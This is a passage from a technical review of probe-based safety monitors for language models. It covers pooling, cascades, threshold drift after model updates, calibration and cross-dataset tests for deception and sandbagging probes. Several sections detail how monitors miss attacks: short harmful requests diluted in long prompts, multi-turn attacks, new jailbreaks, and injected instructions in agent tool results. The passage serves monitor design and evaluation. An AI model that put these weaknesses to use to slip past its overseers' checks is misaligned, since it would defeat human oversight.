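Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token, mean and attention pooling for deception, high stakes and sycophancy on one model, and found that the best rule depended on the behaviour and the data. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that, for detecting invented facts in answers to questions, maximum pooling beat mean pooling in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by about 2 AUROC points on a 100-point scale. Maximum pooling may suit this task because a single wrong name can make an answer false while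 every other token looks normal. Choosing a pooling rule therefore involves guessing where in a text the evidence will be.

### Why long prompts hide a short attack

That guess matters most when the length of the text changes. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens that score +6 each, every other token in the prompt scores −2, and the threshold is 0. The mean score for a prompt of n tokens is

(50 × 6 − 2(n − 50))/n = −2 + 400/n.

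The mean falls below the threshold once the prompt is longer than 200 tokens. Lowering the threshold would not help for very long prompts, because at 900,000 tokens the passage raises the mean by only 0.0004, far less than ordinary variation in the rest of the text would change it.

Attention pooling delays the problem. Suppose the probe has learned to give each harmful token e⁵, or about 148, times as much weight as an ordinary one. The weight on the whole passage is then

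50e⁵ / (50e⁵ + n − 50),

which is 89% in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but less than 1% in one of 900,000:

| Tokens in the prompt | Mean | Attention | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 6 |
| 1,000 | −1.6 | 5.1 | 6 |
| 10,000 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 6 |
| 900,000 | −2.0 | −1.9 | 6 |

In this example, attention pooling detects the passage in any prompt shorter than about 22,000 tokens, so a developer who tested only on short prompts would not see that it fails on longer ones.

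Using the highest token score in a prompt avoids diluting the signal from a short harmful passage, but it also means any ordinary token can trigger a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, the probe flags 0.05% of harmless prompts with 500 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000.

Dilution can weaken a probe on short texts as well. When Bajwa and Poesio reused the high-stakes training data, 53% of the tokens in an example were formatting markers identical in both classes. They left these tokens out because the markers were weakening the pooled signal.

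### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues faced this problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work and ordinary programming. They listed the kinds of traffic they expected and divided them between training and testing. The training set had 3,175 prompts, nearly all short, including 41 multi-turn attacks. The test sets added long prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

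To make long test prompts, they surrounded short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Training on prompts this long is possible but awkward, because their activations do not fit in the memory of the training chips. Even with activations as small as Qwen2.5-7B's, one such prompt would take up about 6.5 gigabytes at two bytes per number. In their experiments, including long prompts made training 22 times as expensive.

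They therefore looked for a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. All their main designs first pass each activation xⱼ through a small neural network to get a vector yⱼ. The attention probe then uses several heads, each with its own vectors qₕ and vₕ, and adds up their results:

Σₕ [Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ)(vₕ · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ)].

MultiMax replaces each weighted average with the highest value at any token:

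Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ).

The rolling attention probe takes weighted averages within a short window of w tokens, usually 10, and keeps the highest one. For a single head with weights αⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ), its score is

maxₜ [Σⱼ αⱼ(v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ αⱼ], with both sums over the w tokens that end at token t.

The average in each window is normalised by that window's weights alone, so text outside the window cannot dilute it. A single odd token is also less likely to trigger the probe than under MultiMax, because the score usually depends on several neighbouring tokens.

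For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting weights, picked the best on short validation prompts, and set its threshold there. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. These are the results for some of the designs, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted monitor for comparison:

| Design | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
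|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

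The linear and attention probes missed most long attacks but flagged almost no ordinary long prompts, as expected from dilution. The selected probe, trained only on short prompts, did nearly as well as the attention probe with the resource-intensive training and missed fewer long attacks than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 55% of the long attacks, so language models can fail on long prompts too.

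Probe design affected error much more than the random starting point for training did. On the researchers' weighted error measure, the typical linear mean probe scored 0.064 and the typical probe of the best design scored 0.025, while picking the best of 100 starting points usually lowered the error by only about 0.003. Design mattered less when training and test data came from the same source. On 12 public datasets, median AUROC was 0.975 for attention probes, 0.969 for attention probes with MultiMax pooling and 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression.

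### How much the design had to fit the test

Kramár and colleagues conclude that better probe design can solve the long-prompt problem without long training prompts. They are right about training, but they still needed long prompts to find out which designs worked. Doubling the number of heads in the MultiMax probe to 20 raised the share of ordinary long prompts it flagged from 8% to 82%. The same 20-head probe flagged only 1.12% of ordinary short prompts, so a developer with no long test data could easily have deployed it.

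The researchers also picked the rolling attention probe after comparing designs on the test sets, which makes its results look slightly better than they should. The same applies to a search they ran with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at a form of MultiMax without any hint from the researchers. The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of ordinary long prompts. It was trained on short prompts, but the scores that guided the search came partly from long ones. Using long prompts only for testing takes much less compute than training on them, but it helps only with shifts that a developer can already imitate.

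The long attacks also suited the new designs, because each one was a short harmful request in a mass of code from public repositories, and a small window can find a request like that. If a user instead spread a harmful project over many harmless-looking steps, no window of ten tokens would contain enough evidence. McKenzie and colleagues found that rolling windows did worse than a plain average on high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is often spread through the text.

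### Multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks

Solving the long-prompt problem did not solve the others on the list. The table shows the share of attacks missed at the same thresholds as before:

| Monitor | Multi-turn attacks | Existing jailbreaks | Newly generated jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Attention | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 29.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% |
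| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

The attention probe trained with long prompts missed 1% of long attacks, compared with 88% for the one trained without them. But its miss rate was less than 8 percentage points lower on multi-turn attacks and on new jailbreaks, and slightly higher on existing jailbreaks. Training on varied data seems to help mainly with the kinds of variation it contains. If so, the 41 multi-turn attacks in the training set may have been too few.

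No probe design was best on every test set. Some designs caught nearly all multi-turn attacks but produced more false positives. A linear probe that takes the maximum of a moving average missed only 5% of these attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the selected probe and 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The exact rates depend on how the researchers weighed the two kinds of error. In an earlier version, they gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight. The rolling attention design then missed 10% of long attacks instead of 3%, and 70% of new jailbreaks instead of 42%. They changed the weighting because they thought the earlier one led to too many misses.

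Kramár and colleagues think broad transfer needs both a good probe design and varied training data. They conclude that robustness to distribution shift remains difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers, and they say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor. Google DeepMind deployed probes based on this work anyway, which makes sense if a probe only has to be useful enough to justify the small amount of compute it uses.

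### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

A cheap probe does not have to decide every case. In a cascade, it handles the cases where its score is extreme and sends the rest to a slower, more accurate classifier. The cascade in Kramár and colleagues uses two thresholds, t₀ and t₁:

- If the probe's score is at or below t₀, treat the prompt as harmless.
- If the score is between t₀ and t₁, ask the larger model.
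- If the score is at or above t₁, treat the prompt as an attack.

To choose the thresholds, imagine sending every prompt to the larger model and then taking some back. Sort the prompts by the probe's score. Let L(k) be the error added by letting the probe clear the k lowest-scoring prompts, and R(k) the error added by letting it flag the k highest-scoring ones. If the probe decides a prompts at the bottom and b at the top, the cascade saves a + b calls to the larger model and adds an error of

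L(a) + R(b).

The two ends do not affect each other, so the developer can keep taking prompts from whichever end adds less error per call avoided. L and R can also be negative, because the probe is sometimes right where the larger model is wrong, so a cascade can be more accurate than the probe or the larger model alone.

A cascade that used the selected probe and sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either model alone. One version of the cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The small gains in accuracy are less certain than the large saving in cost, because the error bars for most of these settings overlap and the researchers tried a range of thresholds on the test data.

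A simpler cascade by McKenzie and colleagues sends the conversations closest to the median probe score to a language model and averages its score with the probe's. The cascade usually matched the language model with half to a third of the computation. It also saved computation with their strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but did not improve on that monitor's best score.

The rule works partly because half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median falls near the boundary between the classes. If only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the median conversation would be ordinary, and the language model would review cases that don't need it. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend this rule for deployment. For the first filter they have in mind, a false-positive rate of 20 to 40% would be acceptable, and at that rate the probe catches far more than 43%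 of high-stakes conversations.

A loose first threshold matters because the larger model can only catch attacks that the probe passes on. If a probe passes on 95% of attacks and the larger model detects 90% of those, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. If the probe passed on only 43%, the cascade could catch at most 43%. Dilution is especially harmful here because it gives a long attack the same confident low score as ordinary text. The larger model also misses some attacks itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about a fifth of the new jailbreaks, and these would have gone undetected even if the probe had passed on every one.

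*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic has tried on live traffic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange between a user and the model. If it flags an exchange, a second stage combines a probe with a separate fine-tuned language model to decide whether to block it. During training, the researchers average the probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens so that an outlying score on one token cannot get a whole exchange flagged.

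In a test on real traffic, where the system could not block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier system. It used one-fortieth as much computation as a single language-model classifier that checks every exchange, and one-eighth as much as a cascade without probes.

The low flag rate is good evidence that false alarms can stay rare on real traffic, which no collection of test sets can fully imitate. It provides little evidence about missed attacks, because nobody had labelled the traffic. To test for missed attacks, Cunningham and colleagues relied on people who spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the system. None found a single method that drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. That result is for the whole cascade, including the fine-tuned model in its second stage, so it does not show how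 well the probes would have done alone.

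## The view that thresholds fail before rankings do

The cascades at Google DeepMind and Anthropic act on thresholds, which developers must choose using existing data. Some researchers think distribution shift often makes the threshold unreliable before it disrupts the ranking of scores. A shift can push many scores across the threshold without changing their order, and a developer who checks only AUROC would conclude that the probe still works. On this view, many failing probes need only a new threshold, not better training data or a better direction.

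### A shift that leaves AUROC unchanged

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. The AUROC is Φ(3/√2), or 0.983. With a threshold of 2.33, the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts and 75% of harmful ones.

Now suppose a shift turns every score s into 1.2s + 0.5. Harmless scores then have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so the false-positive rate becomes

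1 − Φ((2.33 − 0.5)/1.2) = 1 − Φ(1.525) = 6.4%.

The probe also catches more harmful prompts, because their scores have risen too. But if one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the share of flags that are correct falls from 7% to 1.4%. A shift in the other direction, such as 0.8s − 0.3, makes the probe miss most harmful prompts:

| Score after the shift | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
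|---|---|---|---|
| s (no shift) | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| 1.2s + 0.5 | 0.983 | 6.4% | 93% |
| 0.8s − 0.3 | 0.983 | 0.05% | 39% |

Users would soon complain about the extra false alarms in the second row. The case in the third row is more dangerous because its main visible sign is that the probe raises fewer flags.

In both cases, changing the threshold restores the original rates of 1% and 75%. The new threshold is 1.2 × 2.33 + 0.5 = 3.30 in the second row and 0.8 × 2.33 − 0.3 = 1.56 in the third.

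Strict thresholds are especially sensitive to such shifts because a normal distribution falls off more steeply further from its mean. Adding half a standard deviation to every harmless score multiplies a false-positive rate of 20% by 1.8, a rate of 5% by 2.5 and a rate of 1% by 3.4.

### Sixteen model updates

Shire and Kim measured how often this happens when a developer replaces the language model under a probe. They trained linear probes for harmful prompts on one version of a model and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the probe on the next version with the same threshold and test prompts. They did this for 16 updates to public models with up to 9 billion parameters, and repeated the test for two of those updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests.

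In 11 of the 18 tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest rise came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. The probe had flagged 1.01% of harmless prompts before the update and flagged 15.12% afterwards. AUROC fell by 0.0058 in this test and moved by no more than that in any other. These are six of the 18 tests:

| Update | Change in false-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
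|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | × 17 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | × 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | × 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last step of post-training | × 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

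(The first ratio is 17 and not 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.)

The more dangerous failure occurred when Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from v0.1 to v0.2, and the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from about three quarters to about a third. This was the only test in which the false-positive rate fell by half or more, so it can't show how common such failures are.

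The rate of 11 in 18 may overstate the risk for a typical deployment, because a company with a deployed chatbot would normally replace one chat model with another. In nine of the tests, the old model was a base model and both versions read the prompt as raw text. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of these. Most of the other nine tests replaced one chat model with another or followed a chat model through successive steps of its post-training, and only three of the nine showed a large change. In two of those three, the false-positive rate at least doubled, but the prompt format had changed along with the model, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

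The type of fine-tuning also seems to matter. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset, the threshold's error was more than five times as large as after the same amount of training on everyday instructions. At the worst layer, 25 steps of safety training raised the false-positive rate to 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for everyday instructions. The average harmless prompt had moved towards the harmful side of the probe. Shire and Kim trained only one model on each dataset, but their result matters because developers might not think to check a probe after making a model safer.

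False alarms were especially common on harmless prompts with alarming words. After the update from base to instruct, a middle-layer probe on Mistral-7B flagged 48% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 5%.

### Why an AUROC check misses the damage

Researchers who judge a probe by its AUROC can reach a much more favourable conclusion about similar updates. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and ran them unchanged on each model's chat version and a reasoning version. AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and Tsatsos concludes that developers can reuse such probes. But on another dataset, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos used the default threshold, which was not set to achieve a particular false-positive rate,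 so these probes might be usable with a better threshold.

Duan considers a probe stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. Shire and Kim also applied these criteria, and none of the 18 tests met either one. At other layers in the nine tests that started from a base model, the criteria caught only about 2% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved.

Comparing the two models' activations overall is also unreliable. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.993 on a standard similarity measure (where 1 is a perfect match) at every layer tested, but the false-positive rate tripled.

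A developer can find most of the damage without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counting how many the probe flags. This count identified 94% of the layers with a large change and correctly cleared 89% of the others. Some errors occur because only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts score above a 1% threshold, so chance has a large effect on the count.

### The two-moment model

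Shire and Kim explain most of the changes by the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, which are measures of a distribution's first two moments. If these are μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the model replaces each old score x with

μ₁ + (x − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the results reach the old threshold. In the worked example, this formula is exactly 1.2x + 0.5. In real data it is an approximation, because an update can move individual prompts in different ways.

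They fixed their predictions about this model before scoring the nine later updates at seven layers each. The model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in the false-positive rate in 57 of the 63 cases, but the rate barely moved in 41 of the 63, where predicting no change would have done as well. In the 22 cases with a larger change, the two-moment model was close 17 times. A simpler model that used only the shift in the mean was close nine times, so the change in spread also matters.

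The model can explain a change only after it has happened, because μ₁ and σ₁ come from the updated scores. It still supports the idea that these updates mostly shift and stretch the scores without mixing up the two classes. Retraining the probe on the updated model also supports this, since it typically changed AUROC by less than 0.01.

### Re-setting the threshold

If an update has mainly moved and stretched the scores, the repair is simple and leaves the probe's weights unchanged. The developer runs the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and picks a threshold that 1% of the new scores reach. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests that started from a base model. Mapping the new activations back towards the old ones, as Duan proposes, did not reliably restore the false-positive rate.

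The new threshold restores the old false-positive rate but not necessarily the old true-positive rate. After the Mistral-7B update, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts with the new threshold, down from 40% before the update. On the second dataset it caught 63%, down from 71%. In the other seven tests, the true-positive rate stayed close to its old level or rose.

For re-setting the threshold to work, the stored prompts must resemble the harmless prompts in deployment. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which re-setting a threshold on prompts from a different population left the false-positive rate off target. The repair can therefore fail when the users change, even though it works well when the model changes.

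The prompts used to reset the threshold also have to be harmless. A developer without a set of harmless prompts might use unlabelled traffic and set the threshold to flag the same share of prompts as before. This works if the share of harmful prompts stays the same. But when Shire and Kim raised that share from 1% to 5%, harmful prompts made up most of those flagged. The false-positive rate fell to less than a third of its target, and on one dataset the probe caught only 21 to 23% of harmful prompts.

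### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

Even without any shift, a threshold that flags 5% of the calibration set may flag more than 5% of new harmless prompts. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports a simulation of 1,000 datasets in which choosing the threshold this way kept the true rate of false positives below 5% only about half the time. The calibration scores are a random sample, so the threshold is about as likely to be too low as too high.

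Small calibration sets make the error larger. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), researchers reset a probe's threshold on 100 harmless prompts after fine-tuning changed the model. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 5% and got between 4 and 9% on new prompts. With 100 examples, the true rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so chance alone could explain much of that range.

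To be confident that the true rate is below a limit α, a developer needs a minimum number of examples. Take n independent harmless examples and use the safest threshold they can support, which is to flag only prompts that score above all n of them. Let c be the score that a share α of all harmless prompts exceed. The true false-positive rate is above α only if the threshold is below c, which happens only if all n examples scored below c. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of this is

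(1 − α)ⁿ.

For 95% confidence, it must be at most 0.05. Solving for n gives

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α).

For α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the developer needs at least 59 examples. Stricter limits require many more:

| Limit on the false-positive rate | Minimum number of harmless examples |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With the minimum of 59 examples, the probe usually misses more harmful prompts than necessary. A threshold at the highest of the 59 scores flags an average of 1/60 (1.7%) of harmless prompts, so it is usually much stricter than the 5% limit requires. With 93 examples, the developer can safely use the second-highest score, and with more examples the false positive rate can move closer to the limit.

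*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares a guarantee that limits the false-positive rate with high probability to a weaker one that needs fewer examples but limits the rate only on average over possible calibration sets. For a 5% limit, the weaker guarantee needs at least 19 examples, and the false-positive rate could still exceed 5% when the threshold is set using a developer's particular calibration set.

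Both guarantees assume that the calibration data come from the same distribution as the deployment data, so neither covers a future shift. A developer can recover the guarantee by calibrating again on new data. The minimum of 59 also requires independent examples, because 59 rewordings of the same request would provide little evidence about other requests.

### False alarms per task

An AI agent may take many steps to complete a task, and a probe may check every step. If a single flag interrupts the task, the developer needs to know how often the probe interrupts harmless tasks, not how often it flags harmless steps. Suppose the probe has a false-positive rate of p per step and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

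1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 5%, this is 23% for five steps, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. To keep the rate for a ten-step task at 5%, the developer would need about 0.5% per step. In the worked example, that means raising the threshold from 1.64 to 2.57, which reduces the share of harmful steps the probe catches from 91% to 67%.

Errors within a task are rarely independent, because the steps share a topic and much of their text. A probe that wrongly flags 5% of the steps in harmless ten-step tasks will flag 5% of the tasks if the same ones trigger it at every step, and 50% if no task triggers it more than once. A developer therefore can't work out the rate per task from the rate per step alone.

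The developer can solve this by setting the threshold on whole tasks, using the highest score in each harmless task as a calibration score. This accounts for any dependence between steps. Schirmer and colleagues likewise count false alarms over a whole response or conversation. The drawback is that the 59 calibration scores must now come from 59 independent tasks, however many steps each task has.

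### A monitor with high AUROC and no detections

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied these rules to an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. In each case, the agent read a tool result containing an injected instruction, and a monitor had to predict, before the agent's next action, whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. Gao ran each case ten times because the agent's behaviour varied between runs. The thresholds were set using the highest harmless score in each of 100 calibration cases.

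One probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. At the threshold Gao fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack at least once. That result is consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

The AUROC is much better than the detection rate partly because it compares harmful attempts with all the harmless ones, most of which may score low. The threshold depends on the highest-scoring harmless attempt in each case, so a few unusual attempts can push it above the scores of nearly all the harmful ones. The probe also raised no false alarms in the 75 test cases with a harmless attempt, so a lower threshold might have caught some attacks without exceeding the 5% limit.

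Thresholds for other monitors had the opposite problem. Gao set them for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, but a probe on the last token of the request raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases (18.7%), and a monitor that combined this probe with text features raised them in 15 (20%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The most likely explanation is a shift between the two sets, which used different user tasks. A monitor that read only text also reached 20%, so the problem is not specific to activations.

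Choosing a probe by its AUROC can also select the wrong one. In a separate test on predicting whether a model will refuse a request, Gao trained one probe to do well at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC was lower than the ordinary probe's (0.918 versus 0.934), but at the 10% threshold it detected more refusals (81% versus 78%) and raised fewer false alarms. The result was exploratory, and a version aimed at the 5% threshold did worse than the ordinary probe.

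Too few calibration examples can also make good rankings hard to use. On the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues, a monitor that combined a probe with a text classifier had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of positives at the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. Only 69 harmless examples were available for calibration, so the threshold had to be the highest of their scores, and the actual false-positive rate was 0.7%. For a browser agent, Gao had only 23 independent harmless examples, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit. The monitor therefore had no valid threshold and raised no alarms, although its probe had an AUROC of 0.874.

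### When a new threshold does not help

A new threshold can't help if the probe no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, compared two kinds of damage to simulated scores. Adding a constant to every score left AUROC unchanged but reduced accuracy at the old threshold from 0.735 to 0.550. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost after a large shift of this kind, but only 17 to 37% when the difference between the classes shrank relative to the noise.

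Real updates can weaken the ranking too. In 14% of Duan's tests on fine-tuned models, AUROC fell below 0.70. Shire and Kim found smaller losses when they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, with a median of 0.009 compared with Duan's 0.037. They used a different model, dataset and training procedure, and cannot say which explains the difference. Thresholds therefore fail before rankings in some updates, but this is not a general rule.

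A small drop in AUROC can also accompany a large drop in detection at a strict threshold. For high-stakes prompts, Duan reports that AUROC fell by a median of 0.014 across all updates, while the share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. This measure holds the false-positive rate at 1% both before and after the update, so resetting the threshold would not recover the loss. In the worked example, if the mean harmful score fell from 3 to 2.64, AUROC would drop by only 0.014, but the probe would catch 62% of harmful prompts instead of 75%.

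Harmless calibration data cannot reveal such a loss. Suppose the harmless scores in the example stay exactly as they were and only the harmful scores move:

| Mean harmful score | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.983 | 1% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 1% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 1% | 9% |
| −1 | 0.240 | 1% | 0.04% |

A developer who reset the threshold using harmless prompts would choose 2.33 every time and see the same false-positive rate. In the last row, the ranking has reversed, as it did for truth probes on negated statements, so lowering the threshold would add false positives faster than detections.

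New attacks can cause this kind of failure without any change to the model. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected rarely flagged ordinary long prompts but missed many newly generated jailbreaks. Testing it on more harmless prompts would have made the estimate of its false-positive rate more precise but given no information about the missed jailbreaks.

A developer needs labelled harmful examples to measure missed harm. After a model update, the developer can score the old examples again, because the prompts and their labels have not changed. Rescoring would have revealed the drop from 74% to 37% in the Mistral-7B-Instruct update, but it cannot show that a probe misses a kind of attack absent from the stored examples.

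## What a test on unseen data can show

To find out how a probe handles data that its developers have not collected, researchers run it on a dataset that was not used in training. Much of the evidence for the five views comes from such tests, and the views first differ on what a poor result proves. A poor result may not support any of them, because wrong labels and small samples can also give a good probe a low score.

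### Four test designs

The usual test uses a random sample of data from the training sources, held back from training. It can detect a probe that has memorised its training examples, but the topics, formats and labelling rules stay the same, so it provides almost no evidence of how the probe performs under distribution shift.

A more demanding test is to train a probe on all datasets but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared this with testing on held-out examples from the training datasets, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary text. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.997 on held-out examples and 0.912 on left-out datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

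Most of these datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so AUROC can't be calculated for each one separately. Fomin therefore pooled the scores of probes trained on different data, which can change the AUROC even if each probe ranks its own test set equally well. *Latent Undertow* avoids this problem by averaging the AUROC over the seven left-out datasets that contain both classes. The best design scored 0.918, compared with 0.998 on familiar data, so pooling is probably not the main reason for the drop.

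Leaving datasets out can also change which method looks best. In *Geometry-Lite* (2026), a probe that combined differences between class means from several layers did worse than the best single-layer probe on familiar benchmarks but better on left-out ones, where its AUROC was 0.889 against 0.842.

A third design is a matrix, in which researchers train a separate probe on each dataset and test it on all the others. In August 2026, an independent researcher did this with Apollo's role-playing, insider-trading and sandbagging data on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Mean AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 within a dataset, but the mean of the 30 cross-dataset scores was 0.468.

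An average AUROC near 0.5 can include probes that rank examples well on one dataset and backwards on another. All five probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging ranked most pairs the wrong way round, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 scores average 0.52, so transfer was poor even without these five. But the matrix is a harsh test, because each probe was trained on one dataset and a developer would normally use several. Llama-3.3-70B also wrote all the responses, so the smaller models were processing lies written by another model.

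Yoo and Skapars tested the same transfer, from role-playing to sandbagging, on Llama-3.1-8B and got 0.606, compared with 0.157 for that model in the matrix. The two studies used activations from different layers and filtered the examples differently. A reversal in one matrix is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the two kinds of deception in opposite ways.

Only live traffic is sure to contain the shifts that occur in deployment. Fomin warns that testing on left-out datasets can overestimate or underestimate a probe's performance in deployment, depending on how those datasets differ from real traffic. But live traffic is hard to label. Suppose one exchange in a thousand is harmful, and a probe catches 43% of those while flagging 1% of the rest. In a million exchanges, it misses 570 harmful ones, which are scattered among about 990,000 unflagged exchanges. A reviewer who read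 10,000 unflagged exchanges at random would expect to find about six harmful ones. Reviewing only the flagged exchanges would give a good estimate of how many flags are correct, but not of how many harmful exchanges the probe misses.

### Comparing source-trained and target-trained probes

When a probe does poorly on data from a new distribution, training a second probe on that distribution helps to show whether the activations lack the information or the first probe uses the wrong direction. If the second probe does well, the activations contain information that the first one missed. If both are near chance, a better direction at that layer would not help.

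Yoo and Skapars made this comparison for a probe trained on role-playing. The last column divides the source-trained probe's gain over 0.5 by the target-trained probe's gain:

| Target dataset | Source-trained | Target-trained | Share of the gain that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 | 0.950 | 83% |
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.936 | 47% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 29% |

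On all three datasets, the drop in performance is due more to a poorly chosen probe direction than to information missing from the activations. However, the scores of probes trained on the target data are only a rough guide to what is achievable, because surface cues can make them too high and a shortage of labelled examples can make them too low.

Jayabahu reports a case where a linear probe could not read the information at early layers. In one version of the secret-bit game, the model had to determine the bit by comparing two quantities under a stated rule. On Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on labelled conversations with both allies and rivals stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 at later layers. The quantities and the rule may already have been readable at the early layers, so the chance-level result shows only that no single direction there gave the answer.

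Training a new probe for every condition can itself create differences between conditions. Jayabahu's two Llama-3.1-8B probes that disagreed so sharply about rival conversations came from a larger experiment with 14 variants of a system prompt, in which most of the variation came from the probes. A single probe, trained once on another prompt and left unchanged, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 variants. Probes retrained for each variant had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, which on their own would suggest that some prompts reversed the model's representation of truth.

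### Controls

A text-only classifier shows how much of a probe's score simple text features could explain. Tsatsos trained such classifiers on single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and length alone, then used the best one as the baseline. If a probe beats this baseline on new data, those features cannot account for its whole score. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a test of this kind for probes that identify which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right about the targeted property 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on short phrases or sentence embeddings.

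Sometimes one fact about an example is enough to predict its label well. In the sandbagging data used for the matrix, ranking items only by the question bank they came from gave an AUROC of 0.946. The probes' scores of 0.99 to 1.00 within that dataset are therefore weak evidence that they detected deception.

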